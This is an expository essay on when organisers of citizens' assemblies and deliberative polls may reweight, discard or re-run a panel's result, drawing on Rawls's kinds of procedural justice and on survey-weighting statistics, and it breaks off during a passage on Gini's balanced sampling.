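# Correcting and Re-running Public Panels: Fixing Estimation Error or Substituting an Independent Standard

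## Public panels, three kinds of procedure and three kinds of correction

A public panel is a small group of people who answer questions, or deliberate and vote, on behalf of a larger public. Organisers usually pick the members by lottery or survey sampling, so that a few dozen or a few thousand people can represent a city or a country. Sometimes a panel produces an unexpected result, and its organisers must decide whether to accept it.

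Suppose a city wants to know whether to close its centre to private cars. It draws 100 residents by lot, gives them two weekends with traffic engineers and shopkeepers, and asks them to vote. Earlier surveys had put support at about 40%, but the panel votes 58 to 42 in favour. The organiser then checks the membership list and finds that 60 of the 100 members own no car, compared with 40% of the city's adults. She can reweight the vote so that each car owner counts for more than one person and each non-owner for less. She can discard the result as unrepresentative and leave the decision to the council. Or she can draw another 100 residents and repeat the process. Each of these could be ordinary quality control or a way of getting rid of an unwelcome answer, and an outsider may struggle to tell which.

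### The panels in use

The simplest public panel is a survey sample, whose members answer separately and never meet. For its Public Record survey, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans online. It then weighted the answers to match the population aged 16 and over on state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

Members of a citizens' assembly meet, often over several months, to hear evidence and agree on recommendations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counted 716 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar processes in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants. Members are usually chosen by civic lottery, which the OECD defines as having two stages. A public authority invites a very large number of people chosen by lot, and a second lottery then fills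 the seats from those who volunteer. Most organisers add quotas, according to *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026). *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that some members still drop out just before the start or fail to appear on the first day, so a panel that was balanced when selected may not be balanced when it meets. A panel of 100 is a realistic size, since the six citizens' assemblies held in Canada and Ireland had an average of 90 members, according to Česnulaitytė, who used the OECD's 2020 database.

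James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times. They poll a random sample, then invite its members to a weekend of small-group discussion with trained moderators, balanced briefing papers and sessions in which competing experts answer their questions. At the end, the members answer the original poll questions again. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged.

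AI companies have asked panels of these kinds how their systems should behave. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* had about 1,000 American participants, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had over 1,000 from around the world, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* had 503 from India and the United States.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

Whether the organiser is justified in interfering with the 58 to 42 vote depends partly on what kind of procedure the panel is. The usual vocabulary comes from the political philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). In section 14, Rawls sorts procedures by whether they have an independent standard, a test of the right result that does not refer to the procedure, and by whether any procedure can be sure of meeting that standard.

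Perfect procedural justice has both an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure guaranteed to reach it. Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one person cuts and takes the last slice, he does best for himself by cutting equal slices, because the others choose before him. Rawls notes that this assumes the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as he can get, and he doubts that perfect procedures exist in many cases of practical interest.

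A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is a guilty verdict if and only if the defendant committed the offence, a fact that does not depend on the court. No set of legal rules always produces the right result. A court can follow the law carefully, with no human fault, and still convict an innocent person. People can call this a miscarriage of justice only because there is a standard independent of the trial for judging the verdict.

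With pure procedural justice there is no such outside fact. Rawls's illustration is gambling. If people bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and no bet favours either side on average, then the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. It would make no sense to look for a correct distribution, because fair betting could have produced any division of the original stake. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, uses a lottery as its example, which works the same way and is closer to how panels get their members. Any ticket-holder may win fairly, so long as each ticket has an equal chance.

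For the pure kind, Rawls says the procedure "must actually be carried out" for its result to be fair. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair gambling, so if that possibility were enough, a thief could justify keeping stolen money by describing a card game in which he might have won it. For the same reason, the city cannot skip the panel and announce a vote that a fair panel might have cast. If an official left one district out of the draw, the city has not yet carried out the procedure it promised. This is an execution failure, meaning a breach of the procedure's own rules. A surprising vote is not in itself an execution failure, though it may prompt someone to look for one.

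Rawls wants a social system whose results count as just without anyone inspecting them one by one, but he also requires that they stay "within a certain range". He does not elaborate on the range there, but a procedure with limits on acceptable outcomes has at least a trace of an independent standard.

A public panel's mechanics do not determine which kind of procedure it is, and Rawls's own use of the distinction helps to explain why. He treats a just society's distribution of income and wealth as a case of pure procedure. A utilitarian, who judges every distribution by whether it yields the greatest net satisfaction, has an independent standard and so regards the same institutions as an imperfect procedure for reaching it. A panel can also be read either way. If the city held the vote to learn what its adults would decide after two weekends of study, there is a fact the panel can get wrong,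 as a trial can. If the city agreed beforehand that whatever 100 fairly drawn residents decided would be the decision, the panel resembles the betting table, and the 58 to 42 vote is not an estimate of anything.

Actual panels can mix these kinds of procedure. The draw for seats is close to a pure procedure, since no particular resident was the right person for seat 17, but the organisers may still want the vote to reflect what the wider public would think. Quotas complicate the draw because they set a standard for the panel's makeup before anyone draws a name.

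### Target, estimate, sampling error and bias

A panel's target is the quantity or judgment outside itself that it is meant to estimate, if it has one. The estimate is the figure the panel produces, 58% in the city's case. People who argue about whether a panel's estimate was wrong often have different targets in mind. One target is what the public thinks now, and another is what the public would think after learning about the issue, which is the stated target of a deliberative poll.

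The gap between those two can be large. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that in a 2011 deliberative poll on Korean unification, support among South Korean participants for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% before the discussions to 78% after them. The 78% figure looks badly wrong as an estimate of current opinion, but it may be accurate as an estimate of informed opinion, in which case 43% would be the misleading figure. The city's surveys and its panel could likewise both be right.

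Estimates miss their targets for two different reasons. One is sampling error, which is due to chance. Another 100 residents, picked in the same way, would have given a somewhat different figure. Pollsters express the likely size of this error as a margin of error. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the example of a survey with a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points in which 58% of a state's adults approve of their governor. The figure for all the state's adults then probably lies between 55% and 61%. By the usual convention, a range built this way should contain the true figure in 95 samples out of 100.

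Small panels have much larger margins of error. For a simple random sample of 100 people the margin is about 10 points, so the city's 58% is compatible with anything from roughly 48% to 68%, including a narrow majority against the closure. But if only 40% of the city would have voted yes under the same conditions, a fair random draw would include 58 or more supporters less than once in a thousand tries. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation of the surprising result. Either the two weekends changed people's minds, the earlier surveys were wrong, or the selection was biased.

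This tilt is bias, an error that pushes in the same direction each time. If people without cars are more likely to accept the invitation, every panel the city draws will tend to have too many of them. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* shows the effect of bias using a survey with a margin of error of 3 points. Without bias, the survey's estimates usually fall within 3 points of the truth, but a bias of plus 10 points means they usually fall between 7 and 13 points too high. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still be centred 10 points above the truth.

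The margin of error measures only sampling error, the error due to chance in who is selected, and strictly it applies only where each person has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A civic lottery that fills its seats from volunteers does not quite meet that condition, so the 10-point margin for the city's panel is an idealisation. According to *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, survey statisticians have long recommended mean square error instead, which combines sampling error with other kinds of error, including bias. But nobody can compute the bias without knowing something about the people who did not answer, and pollsters often know very little about them.

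### Reweighting, discarding and running again

Reweighting means counting some members' answers more than others' so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits. Suppose 48 of the 60 members without cars voted for the closure, and 10 of the 40 car owners did. To match a city in which 60% of adults own cars, each owner's vote counts as one and a half and each non-owner's as two-thirds. The 48 votes then count as 32 and the 10 as 15, so support falls from 58% to 47% and the majority is now against the closure, although no member has changed their vote.

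The calculation is sound only if the car owners on the panel resemble those who stayed away. It also cannot change the panel's conversation, in which 60 people without cars helped shape what the other 40 heard. And it increases the margin of error. In Pew Research Center's tests with online samples of 2,000 people, raking raised the average margin of error from 1.3 points to 1.9. Raking is a common method that adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on several traits.

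Discarding can apply to individual answers or to the entire result. Survey researchers routinely discard individual answers. One of Pew's methods, for example, kept only the 1,500 interviews that best matched a reference sample. Throwing out the whole vote is more drastic because it leaves no estimate. Someone else then has to decide. In the city's case, that is the council, whose members may already have had views about cars.

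A re-run means holding the whole process again, with the same people or new ones. A new draw changes the chance error, but it repeats the bias if the invitations go out as before and the same sort of people accept. A re-run also leaves the organiser with two results. If the second panel votes 46 to 54 against the closure, letting it replace the first defeats the proposal, while pooling the two gives 52% in favour. Unless the organiser chose between these rules before the second vote, she will know which outcome each rule produces when she chooses.

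This problem of timing affects all three corrections. An outcome-blind correction follows a rule that does not depend on what the panel concluded. An outcome-dependent correction is one the organiser would not have made, or would have made differently, had the panel concluded something else. If the city's published plan was to weight the votes by car ownership, the correction that lowers the result to 47% is outcome-blind. If the organiser opened the membership list only because the vote surprised her, and would not have done so had the panel voted 42 to 58, the result expected from the surveys, the correction is outcome-dependent, even though the weights and arithmetic are identical.

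A correction that uses only traits such as age or car ownership, and never the votes themselves, is not necessarily outcome-blind. The organiser could have checked age, district, income or education, and a different vote might have led her to check a different trait. This can happen even if she is honest. Statisticians call it the problem of forking paths, where the choice among many reasonable analyses depends on the data.

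Still, an outcome-dependent correction is not necessarily mistaken. The panel did have too many members without cars, whatever made the organiser look. An outcome-blind rule can also adjust faithfully for a trait that has nothing to do with the vote. So the timing of a correction does not alone determine whether it brings the panel closer to its original target or replaces that target with another.

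## The philosophical argument over when a fair result may be set aside

An organiser can easily defend a correction when the panel broke its own rules, but she has more trouble when the panel ran as planned and voted for something that she, the council or most residents think is a mistake. She called the procedure fair beforehand, so she has to explain what allows her to reject its result.

### The dilemma

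Rawls's definitions supply the material for an argument that she cannot do this if the procedure was pure:

1. Anyone who rejects a result for its content, and not for how it came about, needs a standard that the result fails to meet.
2. Either there is a standard for the right result that makes no reference to the procedure, or there is not.
3. If there is one, the procedure was never pure, since a pure procedure by definition has no independent standard.
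4. If there is none, the result is right because a fair procedure produced it, and nothing in its content can make it wrong.
5. So nobody can consistently call a procedure pure and also reject, for its content, a result that it properly produced.

The political theorist Andrei Poama (2012), in *The Globalization of What?*, applies the same thought to gambling. Someone who wants to adjust the result of a properly run bet to make it more just has misunderstood what betting is. An onlooker may hope that one player wins, but that hope doesn't affect whether the winnings are fair.

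This conclusion still allows the organiser to correct the 58 to 42 vote, as long as she does not also claim that whatever the panel decided would be right. She could say from the start that the panel is a fallible instrument, but she would then have to explain to the residents what it measures. The argument also does not cover every reason for leaving a result unimplemented. A city might accept that the vote was fair but postpone the closure because a flood has emptied its treasury, which does not imply that the panel got anything wrong.

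### Voiding a run that broke the rules

An organiser may reject a result for reasons unrelated to its content. If an official left a district out of the draw, an organiser who voids the vote is enforcing the procedure. The US State Department did the same in 2011 when it voided a visa lottery because the draw had not been random. The dilemma does not apply to these cases, since it concerns only results that a procedure properly produced.

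How serious a breach must be to justify setting a result aside depends on what the panel was for. Suppose the residents of the missing district think about cars exactly as everyone else does. If the panel was meant as an estimate, leaving them out hardly matters, because the expected vote is the same with or without them. The omission matters a good deal if the panel was a pure procedure, because those residents had a right to a chance at a seat. The organiser cannot then excuse it by showing that it made no difference to the result, since a pure procedure has no independently correct result to compare against.

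This reply is weak because almost every panel breaks some rule. A briefing paper arrives late, a moderator talks too much, or a member misses a session. An organiser who looks for breaches only after unwelcome votes will usually find one. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, describes the same temptation in laboratories. When an experiment's result strays too far from what scientists expected, they can always infer that the procedure was at fault and keep their expectations. Piper adds that if they check and find that they ran the experiment properly, but still cannot accept the result, they discover that they trusted the procedure less than they trusted their prior idea of a valid result.

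The organiser may audit the draw because the vote surprised her. If the audit finds no error and she still wants another panel, that shows she is judging the result by an independent standard, regardless of what she told the residents when she invited them.

### The panel as an estimate of what the public would decide

A more ambitious reply treats the whole public's decision and the panel's vote differently. The public's decision is a matter of pure procedure: whatever the city's adults decide as equals is the city's decision, and there is no further test of whether it is right. The panel of 100 is an imperfect procedure for finding out what that decision would be. The organiser may therefore correct sampling errors, because they make the panel a less accurate guide to the public's decision. She may not change a result because she dislikes it, since there is no independent standard for the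 public's decision that would justify the change. For example, she could give more weight to the votes of the 40 car owners, but she could not discard the vote on the ground that the closure will hurt shops.

Fishkin's account of the deliberative poll comes closest to the lower level. In a 1991 book that Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* quotes, he wrote that such a poll "models what the public would think" if it had a better chance to assess the issue. The poll is meant to estimate what people would conclude under conditions most of them will never experience.

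Other theorists have also treated a vote as evidence of something beyond itself. The political scientist William Riker argued that elections exist so that voters can remove officials, not to discover a popular will. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that someone can believe in a popular will without thinking that the vote creates it, since the vote may only provide evidence of what it is, as summarised in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015). That same year, Joshua Cohen set out what an epistemic view of voting requires: a standard of correct decisions that is independent of the vote, voters who express beliefs about what meets that standard and not just personal preferences, and a process in which voters adjust those beliefs partly in response to what others believe.

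These views seem to support the two-level reply, but Cohen's calls for different corrections than Fishkin's poll does. Cohen's independent standard is justice or the common good, so a panel member's vote is testimony about the right policy. In Fishkin's poll, her vote is evidence of how people like her would vote, whether or not she is right. If the panel is a sample, the car owners should count for more because it has too few of them. If its members are there to judge the right policy, the number of car owners in the city doesn't matter, and the organiser should ask who judges well. She might even exclude both car owners and people without cars who live in the centre, since both have a stake. She could also reject the vote outright if she had better evidence about the common good. Only the sample reading prevents her from setting a result aside because she dislikes its content.

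In discussing majority rule, Rawls interprets voting as Cohen does. In his ideal legislature, every member votes on what justice requires, and the result is an estimate of the answer. He mentions Condorcet's 18th-century argument that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if each voter is right more often than not. But he warns against relying on it, because legislators who have talked to one another do not vote independently. The same caution applies to the city's panel on either reading, because after two weekends of discussion its 100 members' votes are no longer independent, and one persuasive speaker in a small group may account for several of them.

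A further difficulty is that nobody will ever hold the vote that the panel estimates. A court can learn from new evidence that it convicted an innocent man, but the city will never learn that its informed public would have voted 46 to 54. In practice, the organiser can find errors only by examining how she selected the members and how they deliberated. What the panel estimates also depends on the conditions of deliberation. Rawls says of his own theory that people will accept different principles if one describes the circumstances of choice differently. Two weekends with traffic engineers might produce a different informed public from two weekends with shopkeepers. An organiser who changes the briefing after seeing the vote may therefore be estimating something else, even if she calls the second panel a better estimate.

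### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects to giving public panels the power to decide. Supporters say a panel is both a mirror, because random selection makes its members resemble the public, and a filter, because deliberation replaces raw opinion with considered judgment. Lafont argues that neither claim can justify handing over decisions without undermining the other.

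If panels are justified by the quality of their decisions, there is no reason to insist that their members resemble the public. Experts might decide better than laypeople with a few days' preparation. Foreigners might add useful perspectives, and excluding biased citizens, as courts try to do when they select juries, might improve impartiality. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a representative sample were always the best possible group of judges. Lafont adds that if raw public opinion deserves no special hearing, the argument would apply beyond traffic policy and count against elections too, since people vote in them without any deliberative filter.

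If the justification is instead resemblance, other residents should trust the panel because its members are like them. But the filter is meant to change members' minds, and it does. A resident who still opposes the closure cannot know whether she would have been among those who changed. If she has to accept the vote anyway, she is deferring to people whose conclusion she does not share and whose discussion she did not hear, which Lafont calls blind deference. The epigraph to Lafont's essay is a sentence in which Fishkin distinguishes a sample of several hundred speaking for the nation from the whole citizenry speaking for itself.

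Fishkin has replied that the deference need not be blind, because a well-run panel also makes its reasons public. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll on Japan's pensions. Support for a system of individual, privately invested accounts fell from 69% to 29% once participants had considered the risk they would bear in retirement. People who did not take part can follow that reasoning. A government has to do something about pensions, so it must choose between the majority view before the discussion and the one after, and the later view is the better guide because participants had considered the evidence.

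This is a good answer to the question of whom a government should listen to, but a weaker answer to Lafont's question of who has the right to decide. Panels can still be useful on her view. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, she prefers using panels to support citizens' own participation over giving panels power. Corrections are much less troubling when a panel is used this way, because the organiser can publish the 58% and the reweighted 47% together, with the reasons for each, and let residents argue about them.

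### Whether a decision nobody made can bind anyone

The two-level reply assumes that the public's decision has the authority of a pure procedure. But when a city needs a panel, the public has not decided anything. So the reply depends on whether a decision the public would have made, but did not, can have that authority.

Rawls requires people to carry out a pure procedure because claims about what *could* have happened would excuse almost anything. This objection does not apply to a claim about what the public *would* have decided, which is more specific. But Rawls also holds that a fair procedure makes its result fair only when people carry it out, and this applies equally to claims about what would have happened. If two people talk about tossing a coin for £100 but never do so, neither owes the other anything, even if a physicist later proves that the coin would have landed heads.

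Rawls himself faces a version of this problem because his theory rests on a hypothetical agreement. He asks which principles people would choose for their society in what he calls the original position, where a "veil of ignorance" hides facts such as their own wealth and social position from them. Since nobody has ever made this agreement, he asks why anyone should care about it. He answers that the conditions built into the original position are ones we already accept, or could come to accept after reflection. On this view, the imagined agreement brings together reasons we already have, rather than binding us as a signed contract would.

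The same holds for the panel. If an informed public would close the centre to cars, that is a reason for the council to close it, and perhaps a strong one, but it is not a decision by the public. The lower level of the two-level reply therefore survives, since a panel can be an imperfect estimate of what an informed public would decide, and an organiser can correct its sampling errors. The upper level, which appeals to the public's sovereignty, fails. The organiser still has no grounds to change the result because she dislikes it, since her dislike is not evidence of what other people would decide.

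For the vote to bind the city, then, someone with the power to do so must give the panel that authority. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, whom Poama quotes, imagines neighbours who put him on trial for adultery. Even if their hearing were scrupulously fair, he could answer that his marriage is none of their business, because a fair hearing does not give them jurisdiction over it. A council can give a panel jurisdiction by resolving beforehand that its vote will settle the matter. The vote is then no longer an estimate, and reweighting it would break the rule that gave the panel its power. The shortage of car owners would be a reason for the council to regret the rule, but it would not change what the panel decided.

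### Redefining the procedure

Perhaps the organiser can avoid this problem by describing her procedure as holding one panel after another until one gives a satisfactory answer. She follows that rule exactly, and the last vote is its result. If a pure procedure makes its result right whatever it is, the last vote would seem to be right.

Martin Gustafsson argued in a 2004 paper in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences* that the line between perfect and imperfect procedures depends on how one describes the procedure. Rawls's own examples suggest how. Cake-cutting counts as perfect only because of what he assumes about the cutter, and a shaky hand would make it imperfect. A trial would also always reach the right verdict under equally generous assumptions, such as truthful witnesses, complete evidence and jurors who never reason badly. Poama disagrees about criminal justice, which he thinks can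 only be imperfect. He is right about the trials that courts actually hold, since none of their rules can guarantee a true verdict.

Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument does not help the organiser. Perfect and imperfect procedures both have an independent standard, and the dispute is about how reliably a procedure meets it. Redescribing a procedure can move it from one category to the other, but the standard remains. In "repeat until satisfied", the standard is the organiser's satisfaction. If each new panel has at least some fixed chance of pleasing her, and she never runs out of money or patience, she is practically certain to get a vote she likes, which makes this close to a perfect procedure for obtaining her own preference.

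Re-running a panel only when one side wins also fails Rawls's test of a fair bet, in which no player can expect to gain on average. A gambler who can cancel each losing bet and play again expects to gain. The members of the first panel are in the position of her opponent, because their result stands only if the other side wins. If the rule was announced only after they reached their result, they never agreed to it.

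A council can fairly hold more than one panel if it sets the rule before the vote. It could announce that it will hold three panels and pool the votes, or that any margin under 10 points, in either direction, will lead to a second panel. The second rule depends on the vote, but it treats both sides alike, and nobody can know whom it will help when the council adopts it. Rawls's veil of ignorance has a similar purpose. He observes that a man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knows he is poor may propose the opposite. An organiser who chooses her description after reading the vote has the kind of knowledge that the veil excludes.

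Such tailoring undermines even the results the organiser likes. The legal theorist David Luban, also quoted by Poama, recalls that the Nuremberg prosecutors worried that acquittals would discredit the tribunal. In hindsight, he thinks the three acquittals were the best thing that could have happened, because they proved the tribunal was not a show trial. In the same way, a panel's vote for the closure means little if the organiser would have replaced any panel that voted against it.

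### Reflective equilibrium

The best defence of revising a procedure because of its results comes from Rawls's own method, reflective equilibrium. Nobody can tell whether a set of rules is fair just by reading it. If a simple lottery produced a citizens' assembly of 100 men, most people would decide that the lottery was not good enough and add a quota. It would be odd to call this cheating, because they would have learned from the outcome that their rules did not express what they meant by fair selection.

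Rawls builds his theory in the same way. He starts from widely shared conditions on the original position, works out which principles would follow, and compares them with his considered convictions, such as the conviction that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where they conflict, he can change the description of the original position or give up the conviction. He goes back and forth until principles and convictions agree, a state he calls reflective equilibrium, though he allows that further reflection may upset it. Rawls presents the original position as a use of pure procedural justice, so his method is awkward for anyone who thinks that a pure procedure may never be revised in light of its results.

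Piper argues that when Rawls revised his theory in the later Dewey Lectures, he gave the people in the original position an overriding interest in exercising their sense of justice. They would then need a prior idea of justice, which would influence what they chose. In her view, this brings the theory closer to perfect procedural justice, where one decides the right answer first and then rigs the procedure to produce it. The criticism also applies to any organiser who adjusts her panel until it agrees with her.

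Rawls's method offers some protection against this. Each condition he adds must be natural and plausible apart from the principles it helps to produce, and he must sometimes revise his convictions too. For the city, the first requirement means that a resident who welcomed the 58 to 42 vote should be able to see the new rule as an improvement. She could probably accept an effort to recruit more car owners, but could hardly accept a rule that only a vote against the closure is final. The second requirement means that the panel's result must sometimes change the organiser's mind, because an organiser who only ever changes the procedure is not looking for an equilibrium.

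The method also offers little guidance on overturning a result that already stands. The original position is a thought experiment, so Rawls can rerun it without anyone losing anything, but a real procedure leaves people with claims. Rawls himself says that a distribution cannot be judged apart from what individuals have done in good faith in the light of established expectations. The 100 members gave up two weekends because the city told them what their votes would be used for.

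Rawls drew a useful comparison with baseball in a 1955 paper. A batter may argue that the game would be better with four strikes than three. But if he asks for a fourth strike on this occasion because he thinks it would be best all things considered, people will assume he is joking. Even an excellent argument for changing the rule would not entitle him to another pitch today.

In *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality*, Dai Oba finds the same separation in Rawls's economic theory. Fair transactions can gradually erode the conditions that made them fair, so a pure procedure needs what Oba calls adjustive interventions. Rawls's example is the draft in professional sport, where the teams that finished lowest choose first among the new players. The draft keeps the next season competitive without taking away last season's title. Oba also distinguishes causing a pattern of results from fixating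 on it. An intervention may make some results more common, so long as its aim is a properly working institution and not those results. If the city pays for follow-up visits to households that ignored the invitation, more car owners will sit on its next panel and support for the closure may fall, but the city will have corrected the recruitment without overriding the panel's vote.

This distinction is harder to apply to a one-off decision, because there may be no later decision for the new rules to govern. The council will want to apply its better rules to the same question. If the first panel was advisory, the council can do so without much difficulty, because a second panel adds evidence and the first stays on the record. If the first panel had the power to decide, a second one on the same question overturns its decision, however good the new rules are. The council may still reverse that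 decision as it would any other valid decision, by a new act for which it takes responsibility, but it should not present that act as a correction of the first vote.

### Combining fairness and correctness

So far, a panel has been treated as either aiming at the right answer or making its answer right by being fair. David Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that democratic authority needs both fairness and an aim at the right answer. If only fairness mattered, a city could decide whether to close the centre by tossing a coin, which gives each side an equal chance. People prefer discussion and voting partly because they expect these to do better than a coin. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues more generally that part of democracy's value lies in applying intelligence to the question of what should be done.

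Correctness alone cannot explain a result's authority either. Estlund quotes Rousseau's claim that when the vote goes against me, it proves only that I was wrong about the general will. Few people on the losing side of a 58 to 42 vote would accept that, and they may have good reasons for thinking the majority mistaken. If authority came from being right, they would have no reason to comply. The city could not avoid this problem by appointing the wisest people to decide, because residents reasonably disagree about who those people are. Estlund's solution, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, is that a result can bind people even when it is wrong, because it came from a procedure that is acceptable from all reasonable points of view and tends to do better than chance.

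The existence of an independent standard does not by itself entitle the organiser to enforce it, though people often assume this without noticing when they pose the dilemma. A trial is the standard example of a procedure with a right answer, yet in many legal systems a prosecutor cannot retry an acquitted defendant just because she is sure of his guilt. Rawls similarly holds that citizens who accept a majority vote submit their conduct to it but do not have to submit their judgment. A council could therefore be right that the closure is a mistake and still not be entitled to set the vote aside, if it had promised to abide by the result.

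Estlund's view requires a panel to have some tendency to reach good decisions. A one-sided briefing or a badly skewed membership weakens that tendency whichever way the vote goes. An organiser can check for such defects, and they are grounds for correction regardless of the result. It is much harder to establish whether a sound panel makes better decisions on traffic policy than a coin toss, and the theory cannot settle that question.

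Rawls also describes quasi-pure procedural justice, which falls between the pure and imperfect kinds. Sometimes principles of justice rule out extreme policies but leave a range of acceptable ones. Within that range, the majority's decision is authoritative in practice, though it does not define what is right. The city could do this by announcing beforehand that any plan must keep access for ambulances and disabled drivers. The council could then refuse a closure that lacked this access, but it would have to accept a vote for one that kept it, even if it had hoped the panel would vote against closure.

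An organiser who gives her reason for a correction also commits herself to a standard, and so to a view of what the panel was for:

| Reason for the correction | Standard it invokes | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| An official left a district out of the draw | The panel's own rules | Voiding the run and holding it as promised |
| Too few car owners sat on the panel | What the whole public would decide under the stated conditions | Reweighting or a new draw if the panel was an estimate, but not if the city had given it the decision |
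| The vote crosses a limit that the council published beforehand | A range of acceptable results | Refusing that vote, but no vote within the range |
| The council thinks the closure would do harm | The right policy, or the common good | Declining the advice of an advisory panel, in the council's own name |
| The recruitment method tends to miss certain people | Considered judgments about fair selection | New rules for later panels |
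| The organiser hoped for a different answer | Her own preference | Nothing |

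## The mathematics of reweighting, redrawing and repeating

An organiser who treats her panel as an estimate of what the whole public would decide can try to correct it by reweighting the votes, redrawing the members before they meet, or repeating the whole process. These methods act on different errors, and each can move the estimate further from its target.

### Reweighting the votes

Suppose a neighbouring city asks its own panel of 100 whether to close the centre to cars. Seventy members are university graduates, and 42 of them (60%) vote yes. The other 30 are not graduates, and 9 of them (30%) vote yes. The raw result is 51% in favour, but graduates make up only 40% of the city's adults.

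The standard remedy is poststratification. The organiser sorts the members into groups after the vote and averages the groups' results according to each group's size in the population:

$$\hat{p}=\sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of the population, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of its panel members who voted yes. For this panel the sum is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, so the majority is now against the closure. She would get the same figure by weighting each member by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Each graduate then counts as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57 of a vote, and each non-graduate as 0.6/0.3, or 2 votes.

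The result now depends heavily on 30 people. If one non-graduate changes her mind, the weighted result moves by 2 points, where the raw result would have moved by 1. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of member $i$. The panel's weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 142.9, so the effective sample is 10,000/142.9, or 70. The margin of error grows from about 9.8 points to 11.6. The weighted 42% is therefore compatible with anything from about 30% to 54%, and the organiser cannot rule out that most of the city would vote yes.

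Kish's formula is an approximation because it uses only the weights, not the votes. A calculation from the votes within each group gives a slightly smaller margin, 10.9 points. If the panel had begun with 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates who voted at the same rates, the margin would have been 9.2 points, because balancing a panel before it votes loses less precision than reweighting it afterwards.

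These margins leave out bias. As with the car owners, the weighted figure is right, apart from chance, only if the people who took part resemble those in the same group who did not. Suppose the non-graduates who gave up two weekends were unusually attached to their cars, and that 45% of all the city's non-graduates would have voted yes, not 30%. The true figure is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%. The raw result was right by luck, because the panel had too many graduates but its non-graduates were less likely to vote yes than those in the city, and the two errors cancelled out. Weighting corrected only the first error, which made the organiser's estimate 9 points too low. She cannot discover this from the panel's votes, because they don't show how the non-graduates who stayed at home would have voted.

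Elections allow a check on this assumption, since the public eventually votes. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined the 60,000 respondents of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey whose organisers choose respondents one by one to match the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Chooi left out the study's later weights, which use the election result. The matched sample still underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote in state after state. The typical error was 13 points for Trump and 5 points for Kamala Harris. Among respondents whom records confirmed as voters, the error for Trump was still 12 points. Matching on demographic traits had not made respondents resemble the people who did not respond.

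An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows how a slight unwillingness to respond can do so much damage:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between answering the survey and supporting the candidate, $f$ is the fraction of the population that answered, and $\sigma$ is the spread of opinion, about 0.5 in a close race. Texas had 4,222 respondents and 11.4 million voters, which makes the middle term about 52. A correlation of only −0.0044, Chooi's average across the states, produces an error of about 11 points. Chooi also computed an effective sample size, which was 19 for Texas. Unlike Kish's, it accounts for bias as well as noise. Respondents who never voted explain part of the drop from 4,222 to 19, but the average correlation was still −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout.

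Chooi cut the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5 by using the average correlation from the 2016 election. A panel organiser has no such record, because nobody ever holds the vote that her panel estimates. She has to defend the resemblance assumption by argument, which becomes harder as fewer people accept the invitation. She also has to choose which traits to weight on, and reasonable analysts choose differently.

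The formula needs a separate answer from each member, and that answer must not depend on who else was in the room. The organiser therefore can't reweight a recommendation that the members write together. Suppose the 100 members agree on a text that closes the centre at weekends, exempts tradespeople and promises a review after a year. Nobody can tell which clauses would survive if each non-graduate counted twice. If the members approve the text unanimously, support is 100% under any weights. With 60 non-graduates present, somebody might also have proposed cheaper bus fares in place of the exemption, and reweighting can't account for that proposal because nobody voted on it.

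Even when members vote individually, reweighting their votes cannot change the discussion that came before, so an organiser who wants a different discussion needs a different panel.

### Choosing a balanced panel without chance

She might avoid the problem by picking members who together match the population, instead of holding a lottery. Italian statisticians tried this on a national scale in the 1920s. According to Langel and Tillé (2011), in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*, the national statistical office had to make room for a new census but wanted to keep a representative part of the 1921 one. Gini and his colleague Galvani calculated that 29 of the country's 214 districts, drawn at random, had only about an 8% chance of coming close to the national average income. So they chose 29 districts deliberately, so that the sample's averages on seven traits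 would match the country's, and kept the complete records of those districts.

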